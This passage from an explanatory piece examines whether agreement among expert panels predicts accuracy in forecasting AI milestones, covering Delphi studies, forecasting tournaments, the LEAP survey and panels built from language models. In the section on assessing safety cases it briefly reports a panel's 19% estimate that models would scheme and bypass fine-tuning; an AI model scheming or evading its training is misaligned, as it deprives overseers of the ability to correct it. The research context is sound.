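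Helmer's confidence was close to what the panels' answers implied. For an event with a median date of 1984, the panels' typical ratio gives 2000 as the year by which it was 90% likely. The 1984 picture included a Moon base, so by the experts' own figures there was about a 90% chance of one by the end of the century.

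## What recent expert panels on AI milestones show

The AI forecasts made in 1964 took decades to reach their target dates. Some made since 2022 reached theirs within three years, and one nearly did while the panel was still answering. These recent forecasts allow a much quicker test of whether agreement goes with accuracy, although most of them don't come from Delphi studies.

### Delphi studies and their relatives

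Researchers have run a number of Delphi studies on AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a review by Alon and colleagues (2025) of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024, on subjects including health care, manufacturing and the general development of AI. (Sarma and his colleagues work at RAND. Language models did most of the drafting of their report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

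Some Delphi studies of AI cover its effects or risks rather than when something will happen. In 2024, Ipsos interviewed AI specialists for the British government and then had experts assess and rank ideas about how AI would change the skills people need. *Brace for Impact* (2024) used a Delphi process to study the effects of AI and geopolitics up to 2040. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked how much harm AI might do within five years. When the organisers fix the year, panellists can converge on how likely or serious an outcome is, but not on its date.

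The best-known dates for AI milestones come from other sources. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) debated their forecasts in teams. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed both groups regularly since 2025. Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers in several years. Anyone can post a forecast on the website Metaculus and change it later.

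| Source of forecasts | Do the same people answer the same question again? | What do they see of other people's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' panel | Yes, in three rounds | Charts of the panel's answers, with reasons |
| Persuasion tournament | Yes, in four stages | Other forecasters' arguments |
| LEAP | Rarely | Published results, if they look them up |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Not within one survey | Nothing from that survey |
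| Metaculus | Whenever they like | The crowd's current forecast and comments |

Only the first of these is a Delphi study. The tournament is the most similar of the others, but its participants debated in teams and were rewarded for persuading people. Metaculus works rather like a Delphi study with no final round.

### A Delphi panel on the harms of AI

Saeri and his colleagues recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and questioned them in September, October and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them (79%). The study covered 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable various groups were and how responsible each group was for dealing with the risk. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the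 panel's answers, everyone's written reasons and a summary of those reasons.

That is far more information than Dalkey's students had. But the organisers also filled in each expert's earlier answers on the new questionnaire. This saves the experts time, and it makes stability harder to interpret, since an answer may stay the same only because the expert didn't reconsider it.

For vulnerability and responsibility, the organisers declared consensus if at least 90% of the answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% lay exactly on it. Consensus was much more common at the top of the scale. Experts reached it in 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

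The rule may explain some of this difference. If the median is 5, at least half the panel must have answered 5, so the panel is already close to the required 60%. A median of 3 can occur when only a fifth of the panel answered 3 and the rest split evenly above and below. However, the notes to some of the study's charts mention only the first condition, which is easier to meet at a median of 3, because three of the five points on the scale lie within one point of 3 and only two lie within one point of 5. If the organisers applied only that condition, the experts' agreement at the top of the scale is more impressive than it looks.

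The organisers set no threshold for the forecasts of harm and report means instead. For example, the mean forecast is a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design weapons, will cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes additional precautions. "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to rights or democracy. The 95% confidence interval for this mean is 16.9% to 26.4%.

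That interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's mean, not the range of expert opinion, but we can use it to estimate the spread. 120 experts claimed knowledge of this risk. If all of them answered, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is more than the mean. If only half answered, it would still be about 19 points. Some experts probably put the chance near zero and others well above 50%. Saeri and his colleagues also say that the experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

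The main article gives the final ratings but doesn't compare the spread between rounds, so readers can't tell from it whether the experts converged. The organisers have put their data online, which may let others check.

The forecasts run to September 2030, so nobody can score them yet, and scoring them will be difficult even then. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which implies at least 1.8 expected catastrophes whether or not the risks are related. As the organisers point out, the risks probably are related, so several could happen together or none at all. One huge cyberattack might also count as three or four of the risks. Five years without a catastrophe would be evidence, though not conclusive, that the panel was too pessimistic.

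Feedback within the panel could not have corrected pessimism that every member shared. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. They describe the panel's judgements as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude, but this is a loose standard under which 2% and 20% would count as consistent.

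### Four months of argument in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change.

Participants made their forecasts in four stages: first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions that nobody can score for decades, participants also had to predict the others' answers.

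This design gave participants a much better chance to persuade each other with reasons than a standard Delphi study does. They had months to question each other and could earn rewards for explaining themselves well, whereas participants in Rowe and Wright's experiments read short notes from strangers.

Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups nevertheless still disagreed substantially about the risk from AI after months of structured deliberation. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

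The result is an exception to the tendency Dalkey described for a wide first-round spread to keep shrinking. It also counts against the idea that people will always drift towards the majority view if they hear it for long enough. However, the participants had some protection from that pressure. They had spent the second stage with their own group, and each group had a reason to discount the other's views, since the superforecasters had better forecasting records and the experts knew more about the subject. A Delphi panellist who sees a single anonymous median has less reason to resist it.

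If the organisers had combined both groups into one panel, they could have reported a single median between 0.4% and 3%, and readers would not have known that the panel consisted of two camps. Under a fixed-spread rule, the rounds might never have ended.

Everyone went through the same process, so without a control group the tournament can't show how much the discussion changed the forecasts.

### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

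The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. Those questions covered renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear and biological weapons, and progress in AI.

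Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. They forecast how well the best AI models would score by June 2025 on three sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also made forecasts about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

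| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 12.1 points | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 17.8 points | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 23.4 points | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 6.3 points | 3.7 |

In percentage points, the groups agreed most about the Olympiad, which surprised them most, and least about QuALITY, where they did best. The Olympiad gap was bound to be small in percentage points because both forecasts were below 10%. Measured as a ratio, it was the largest of the four. Four questions are too few to show whether agreement goes with accuracy, and comparing the two groups' forecasts doesn't show how much individuals differed within each group.

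The table is better evidence of shared error. Any weighted average of the two groups' Olympiad forecasts lies between 2.3% and 8.6%, so no weighting would have produced a good forecast. After four months of exchanging arguments, neither group had the information that would have corrected the other.

The experts did better on all four questions, but the four results are not independent. The same rapid improvement in language models raised the scores on all the tests, so anyone who expected faster progress in general would have done better on each. The Institute found no clear link between accuracy on the near-term questions and views on long-term risk, so the results did not settle the argument about extinction.

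### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, LEAP, surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month, with members of the public for comparison. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

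Most LEAP waves cover new subjects, and the eighth was the first to repeat a question from the original wave of summer 2025. LEAP therefore has no sequence of rounds that could end in a consensus. However, the Institute publishes the questions and forecasts online, and panellists may well read them, so they can influence one another without formal feedback. Nobody has a record of which forecasts each panellist saw.

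In this wave, the median forecast date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means an AI system on sale to the public that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Both dates assume that AGI will exist before 2100. The Institute first asked how likely that was, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. Combining the experts' two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s.

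The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, under the same condition. These years describe the typical expert's own uncertainty, unlike the quartiles of a Delphi panel, which show how much the experts disagree. As an example of disagreement, Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 LEAP question about whether AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of hard problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

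The AGI question is when more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. The outcome therefore depends on expert agreement, and could also depend on who is on the panel at the time. If panellists became stricter about what counts as outperforming a professional, the date would move later without any change in the technology.

Some of the wave's shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a software task AI models can complete, measured by the time it takes a skilled person. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds at two-hour tasks 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the record at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

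On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days, the record had passed the public's forecast and come within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Unless METR revises its figures, the record can only rise, so the experts' forecast could turn out to be too high by less than 20 minutes, while there is no limit on how far it could fall short.

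A published trend may explain why the groups agreed so closely. METR had found that the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Extending 1.5 hours at that rate to the end of December gives about 3.4 hours, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. If many of them used this trend, they agreed because it was well known, and one unusually good model could make all their forecasts wrong.

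They didn't apply the trend consistently, though. The median expert predicted that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and the public said 2037. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours in April 2026, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. The experts may have expected progress to slow down, or they may have answered a question about a distant date more cautiously than one about December.

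The repeated question was how AI's impact by 2040 would rate on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 includes agriculture. The table shows the average level expected by people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
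|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups raised their forecasts, the superforecasters by more. If the two groups had simply moved towards the centre, the experts would have lowered theirs. New evidence about AI that reached both groups would explain these changes better than a wish to agree, although the superforecasters may also have read the experts' published forecasts.

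Larger individual changes mostly cancelled out in these averages. About 15% of the experts and superforecasters raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. A stability rule based only on the averages would have missed these changes.

In 2022, months of argument barely changed the two groups' forecasts about extinction. In 2025 and 2026, their forecasts about AI's impact moved closer together without any organised argument. Events seem to have done more than persuasion to bring these forecasters together, though the comparison is loose because the questions and many of the people were different.

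### Agreement between surveys, markets and models

Readers often compare forecasts from different sources and take similar dates as confirmation. The figures in the next table come from Sarma and colleagues, except for the LEAP medians.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Same survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
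| Samotsvety, a team of skilled forecasters | January 2023 | AGI or AI with a comparable effect on society | About 2043 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI by the website's own criteria | About 2033 |
| Direct Approach, a model by the research group Epoch AI | March 2026 | AI that transforms the economy or society | About 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |

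Some of these matches are partly accidental. The 2023 survey and LEAP's superforecasters both produced a date of 2047, but the forecasts were made three years apart and covered different events, one of them with a condition attached. Definitions can matter more than anything else in the table. The 2023 survey produced dates 69 years apart for two events that sound much alike. Metaculus needs checkable criteria, and Sarma and his colleagues think this makes its target easier to reach and its dates earlier.

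They also report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They call these methods independent and argue that the consistent shift "strengthens the signal". This is right only if the methods' errors are largely unrelated, which is unlikely because the methods are linked in several ways.

The methods draw on much of the same evidence. Modellers use measurements of how computing power has grown and how performance improves with it, and survey respondents read the same measurements. Forecast dates on Metaculus often move earlier after a company releases an impressive model, and researchers surveyed that year have seen the same release. If the model looks better in a demonstration than it proves in ordinary use, every forecast will move too far in the same direction.

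Forecasters also use each other's work. Samotsvety chose its members for their results on Metaculus and other platforms. It prepared its 2043 estimate for Epoch AI's review of forecasts, and Epoch AI rated that estimate the most credible of those based on judgement. Epoch AI also publishes its own model and much of the data that other forecasters use. The people behind Metaculus, Samotsvety and Epoch AI therefore know one another's answers well, even when they are cited as three sources.

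Even companies' spending on AI does not independently confirm the expert forecasts. Sarma and colleagues treat this investment as an implicit forecast, but note that the companies that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions. A company may also spend heavily because it fears a rival will reach a milestone first, even if it is not confident that anyone will reach it soon.

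Suppose that three methods share an error of typically 10 years, and that each also has an unrelated error of its own, typically 5 years. Two of the methods will then usually differ by about 7 years, which looks like fair agreement. Each method is typically off by 11.2 years and the average of all three by 10.4, so consulting two more methods removes less than a year of error.

Forecasters may also agree out of habit. Armstrong and Sotala's 2015 study, cited by Sarma and his colleagues, found in limited data that people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. The recent forecasts fall in the same range. The survey median of 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and LEAP's dates of 2047 and 2050 were 21 and 24 years away in 2026. If people say "about two decades" when they don't know, their forecasts will agree closely even without shared evidence.

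A forecast that left out recent AI progress would be a better check. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, built a model that starts from how often past attempts to develop transformative technologies succeeded. Under its basic assumptions, it gives dates around the middle of the century. When it also includes the rapid growth of computing power in AI research, its dates can be as early as the 2030s. As expected, the model agrees better with the other forecasts once it uses some of the same evidence, so that agreement confirms less.

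Many people who think about AI in different ways now expect these milestones earlier because developments since 2020 surprised them, and they may have been right to change their minds. The shift also shows how uncertain the earlier dates were. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. The Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 to about 2033 in six years. A Delphi panel in 2020 with a median of 2070 and an interquartile range of ten years would have met many organisers' standard of consensus, but its members' opinions would have been out of date almost at once.

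### Testing panels on milestones that come due soon

Defenders of expert panels can answer that readers no longer have to take the panels' forecasts on trust. The Institute had outcomes for 38 tournament questions in less than three years, and METR's measurements cast doubt on LEAP's year-end forecasts within weeks. With new questions every month, a panel can build a record that the 1964 panels could not have had for decades. Readers can then judge the panel by that record and pay less attention to how closely its members agree.

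This is a strong argument, and it makes the usual excuse for not checking Delphi forecasts much weaker. Organisers of Delphi studies could also use such questions to test feedback. For example, Saeri and his colleagues' panel could have answered a few questions about 2026 in the same three rounds.

The record would need careful reading, because AI milestones tend to arrive early or late together. Twenty questions about test scores may amount to only a few independent trials. A panel that is too cautious about one will probably be too cautious about most, and a panel of enthusiasts could score very well during a period of fast progress without any insight. Questions about regulation, costs and the use of AI in ordinary companies would help to distinguish knowledge from general optimism.

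Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first system with a given capability, its widespread use and its measurable effects on society. Factories, for example, adopted electricity decades before it made them much more productive. Test scores measure something close to the first stage, whereas LEAP's definition of AGI also requires a product on sale at a limited cost. A panel that forecasts test results very well could still be poor at forecasting how widely AI will be used or how it will affect society.

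Leading AI tests also often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release, and some test questions end up in companies' training data. Panel organisers therefore have to keep replacing their forecasting questions, which makes it harder to tell whether a panel is improving or was just given easier questions.

Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting either, as Sarma and his colleagues conclude from the persuasion tournament. If a model reaches the eight-hour milestone in 2027, the forecast by LEAP's experts will have been about three years too late, and the one by its superforecasters about one year too late. Readers would then have good reason to suspect that 2050 is also too late for AGI, but they couldn't work out by how much.

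## What agreement means in a panel of language models

The people who forecast AI milestones had read much of the same evidence, but panellists in a Delphi study run with language models can have far more in common, because they may all be copies of one model. Organisers have a practical reason to use such panels. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study with people typically takes three to four months, and argue that models make the procedure cheap enough to repeat whenever new evidence arrives.

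### Running a panel of models

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used a panel of models to estimate probabilities for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They proceeded as follows:

1. They assigned 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst, to 50 simulated experts. All 50 were instances of one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.
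2. They gave each instance its role and the question, and asked for a probability.
3. They stopped if the standard deviation of the 50 answers was below 10 percentage points.
4. Otherwise, they sent every instance a summary of the group's statistics and the individual answers, and asked again, for up to five rounds.
5. They averaged the answers, giving more weight to instances whose answers had varied less between rounds.

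This fixed-spread rule is easy to pass for unlikely events. If all 50 answers lie between 0% and 20%, their standard deviation can't exceed 10 points. The weighting also favours instances that start near the group's mean, since the feedback gives them little reason to move. An instance that starts far from the mean loses weight if it moves, even towards the truth.

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had posted after the model's training data ended. When the panel's estimates were more spread out, the forecast tended to be wrong more often (p = 0.053, just short of significance at the usual 5% level). But a panel that averages 50% has more room to disagree than one that averages 3%, and its forecast is also more likely to be wrong. The spread may therefore add little to what the average already shows.

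The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd on these questions, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. That isn't the same as being more accurate. Someone who gives every question a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated if 40% of the events happen, but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

Barrett and colleagues then asked about eight possible flaws in a safety case. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models would scheme and bypass fine-tuning. Over ten complete reruns, the results had standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, so the procedure gives similar answers each time. These deviations don't measure the spread among the 50 panellists or how it changed between rounds, and there are no outcomes to compare the estimates with.

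*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) describes a more open-ended study with the same model. The researchers wrote the opening questions and drew each panellist's nationality, education and field at random. Another instance of the model acted as organiser. It turned the panellists' answers into items for them to rate from 1 to 5, then used the average ratings to write new questions. Every run lasted five rounds, whether or not the panel agreed. Because the questions kept changing, the study cannot report how the spread changed between rounds.

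The researchers ran the study 12 times, with 5 or 15 panellists and 5 or 15 questions. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 runs, economic inequality in 11 and sustainability in 3. The forecasts were themes, such as countries building rival AI systems, with no dates or probabilities to score. The researchers acknowledge that the recurring themes may come from the opening questions or from the model's tendencies. The model's training data also ended in October 2023, well over a year before the study.

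### Why assigned roles don't make errors independent

Giving a model a role, such as economist or engineer, changes its instructions but not its weights (the numbers set in training that determine its answers) or the data it learned from. If those data contain too many optimistic articles about fusion power, both simulated experts will tend to give dates that are too early, and averaging their answers won't remove that shared error.

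The 50 answers still differ, partly because of the roles and partly because software picks the model's words with some randomness. Organisers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. Barrett and colleagues set it high to get diverse answers, and found that very low values made the answers too similar. Organisers therefore partly determine how widely the first-round answers spread, which affects the panel's chance of passing a fixed-spread rule.

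Lorenz and Fritz measured how much roles affect estimates. They repeated a human study of how AI might help ransomware attackers, using two panels with the same five roles, one on GPT-5.1 and the other on Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows the average difference between estimates, in percentage points.

| Comparison | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different roles, same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
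| Same role, different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Feedback removed about four-fifths of the difference between roles. But each panel received only its own model's answers, and so the two panels converged on different estimates. Anyone who ran just one panel would have seen near-perfect agreement and no sign that the other model gave different estimates. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between models are better guides to uncertainty than the final spread.

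In another comparison, they replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters". The panel's estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Claude. Two panels of human experts had differed by 16.6 points on the same tasks.

### Models from different companies

Organisers can build a panel from several companies' models, which should make errors less alike but doesn't make them independent. One question in the ransomware study concerned the size of a ransom payment. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. Four of the five panellists on each of two companies' models mistakenly started from $165,000, the product of the two figures, although the question was about the $550,000.

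Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale. They looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one set of tests, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

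Random choice is a low standard, because even independent test-takers would tend to pick the more tempting wrong answers. But Kim and colleagues also found that two models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same company and, after controlling for company, when both models were more accurate. Better models may therefore make a panel more accurate without making its members' agreement more informative.

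Shared errors can also make a majority vote wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

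The best single model scored 90.5%, so using it alone would have been better than taking the vote. But identifying the best model requires knowing the correct answers. For events decades away, organisers have to choose a model by its performance on other questions, and the one that does best on those may not be the best at forecasting 2050.

A smaller test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to give it with high confidence. The dozen or so shared errors were too few for firm statistics, but the researchers warn that agreement between different companies' models is not itself evidence that an answer is correct.

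The models' estimates can also match each other but differ from people's. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study in which specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the median was about 65 millimetres for both the GPT-5.1 and Claude panels, and 120 for the specialists. The two models may share a source of error that the specialists didn't have, so their matching medians don't necessarily confirm the lower estimate.

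### Whether models give way to the group

Experiments with anonymous human panels have shown that panellists can move towards a majority without meeting a forceful person. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* nevertheless treats this bandwagon effect as negligible among models, on the grounds that no model has a stronger personality than another. The researchers didn't test whether their models moved towards the majority.

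Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that models respond to the panel's mean. In the ransomware study, the Claude panel's spread, by their measure, fell from 0.49 to 0.19 after feedback, while the original human panel's fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The GPT-5.1 panel had little room to converge, since its spread started at 0.10 and ended at 0.08. The mean also appeared more often in both models' written reasons than in the human experts'. This is only indirect evidence of conformity, since the feedback summary contained arguments as well as the mean, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

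In a panel of human experts, the group's mean may reflect facts that an individual panellist doesn't know. When the panellists are copies of the same language model with the same briefing, the mean mostly shows what that model usually answers. A copy that revises its answer towards the mean can correct for an unlucky random answer, but the organisers could get the same benefit by averaging the first-round answers.

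*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this difference on 202 Metaculus questions with known outcomes. The three models in each group answered separately, read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and then answered again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others used three copies of one of these models. The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower scores are better.

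| Group | Background information | Before feedback | After feedback | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three copies | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Feedback helped the mixed groups slightly but didn't help the copies. The only significant improvement, from 0.501 to 0.481, is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. This result is fragile because Schneider and Schramm made four comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

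The pattern still fits the idea that models benefit from seeing answers unlike their own. The copies also had a chance to reconsider, so reconsidering alone is unlikely to explain why the mixed groups improved. But the study can't show that the models pooled facts, because the background information hadn't improved their first-round forecasts.

### What cheap reruns make possible

The best argument for panels of models is that organisers can run experiments on them that would be almost impossible with people. Human panellists remember their earlier answers, but with models, organisers can save the first round and run the second several times from exactly the same starting point.

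Organisers could test why models revise their forecasts by running several versions of the second round. Suppose the first-round median for a milestone is 2040. In one version, the models would see this median. In the others, they would see a false median of 2050, only the reasons given in the first round, or nothing. Comparing the results would separate the effect of the median from the effects of seeing the reasons and of answering a second time. Repeating each version many times would average out random differences. On questions with known outcomes, organisers could also check whether a false median makes the models' forecasts less accurate.

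Experiments on human groups can need hundreds of participants, but an organiser could run the same number of groups with language models for little money. The results would describe those models, though, not human experts. The test questions must also have resolved after the models' training data ended, or the models may already have learned the answers.

Reruns can also correct errors. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ransom question, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates came within 6% of the human medians. The panel's sea-level medians fell by 11% to 28% after they added newer observations to the briefing. Reconvening the original specialists to do either would have been slow and expensive.

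Models' accuracy is another argument for using them, but most of the evidence doesn't concern Delphi feedback. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude estimated how often AI systems would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the average of the other systems. The panels answered in a single round, so feedback did not contribute to their accuracy.

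### How accurate AI forecasters have become

AI forecasting has improved quickly since these studies began. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total.

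The article calls Liang's entry a bot and doesn't say whether it combined several models, so the win is not evidence that panels work. Some startups have models from different companies research parts of a question and debate the answer. That is closer to a panel, but according to Hindustan Times, it is unclear whether such techniques give AIs their edge.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made the broader claim in its title, based on the Institute's own ongoing test of forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but a live contest would still be a fairer comparison.

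Another objection is that a system can do well on ForecastBench's prediction-market questions by repeating the current market price, which forecasters are given. Dominus (2026) found that 442 forecasters scored worse than the price they had received, and that none beat it once he corrected for the number of forecasters tested. A system that repeats the price is like a Delphi panellist who simply adopts the median, and a panel of such systems would agree closely but add nothing to the market price.

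The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge on questions about events years away, though capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that AIs have yet to prove themselves on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Long-range technology forecasts often depend on such conditions, including government spending.

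### Panels that mix people and models

Some designs keep human experts and use models to help them. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes one for health care and related fields, where large panels are expensive and the people who summarise the answers may introduce bias. Calleo and Pilla's Real-Time AI Delphi, also from 2025, is another mixed design. Barrett and colleagues suggest showing human panellists the models' forecasts and reasons, and expect this to speed convergence, reduce blind spots and improve calibration.

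Faster convergence is not an advantage in itself. Suppose a panel's first-round forecasts average 2046, with an interquartile range of 20 years. The organisers show everyone a model's forecast of 2034, and each expert moves a quarter of the way towards it. The average becomes 2043 and the range falls to 15 years. The panel's error grows from four years to seven if the event happens in 2050, but falls from eight years to five if it happens in 2038.

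A model can influence the experts even if it only writes the summary. In Lorenz and Fritz's procedure, a model acting as mediator selects the main arguments for higher and lower estimates. If human panellists read such a summary, the whole panel may miss an argument that the model leaves out. Human organisers can leave out arguments too, but if many of them use the same few models, the same omissions could recur across studies.

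Organisers can limit this influence by collecting first-round forecasts before anyone sees a model's output and sending out the original reasons along with the summary. They could also split the panel in half at random, give each half a summary written by a different model, and compare the revised forecasts.

Even an all-human panel may depend on language models. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If many panellists ask the same chatbot for background, they can start the first round with the same errors. Organisers can find out how common this is by asking panellists which tools they used.
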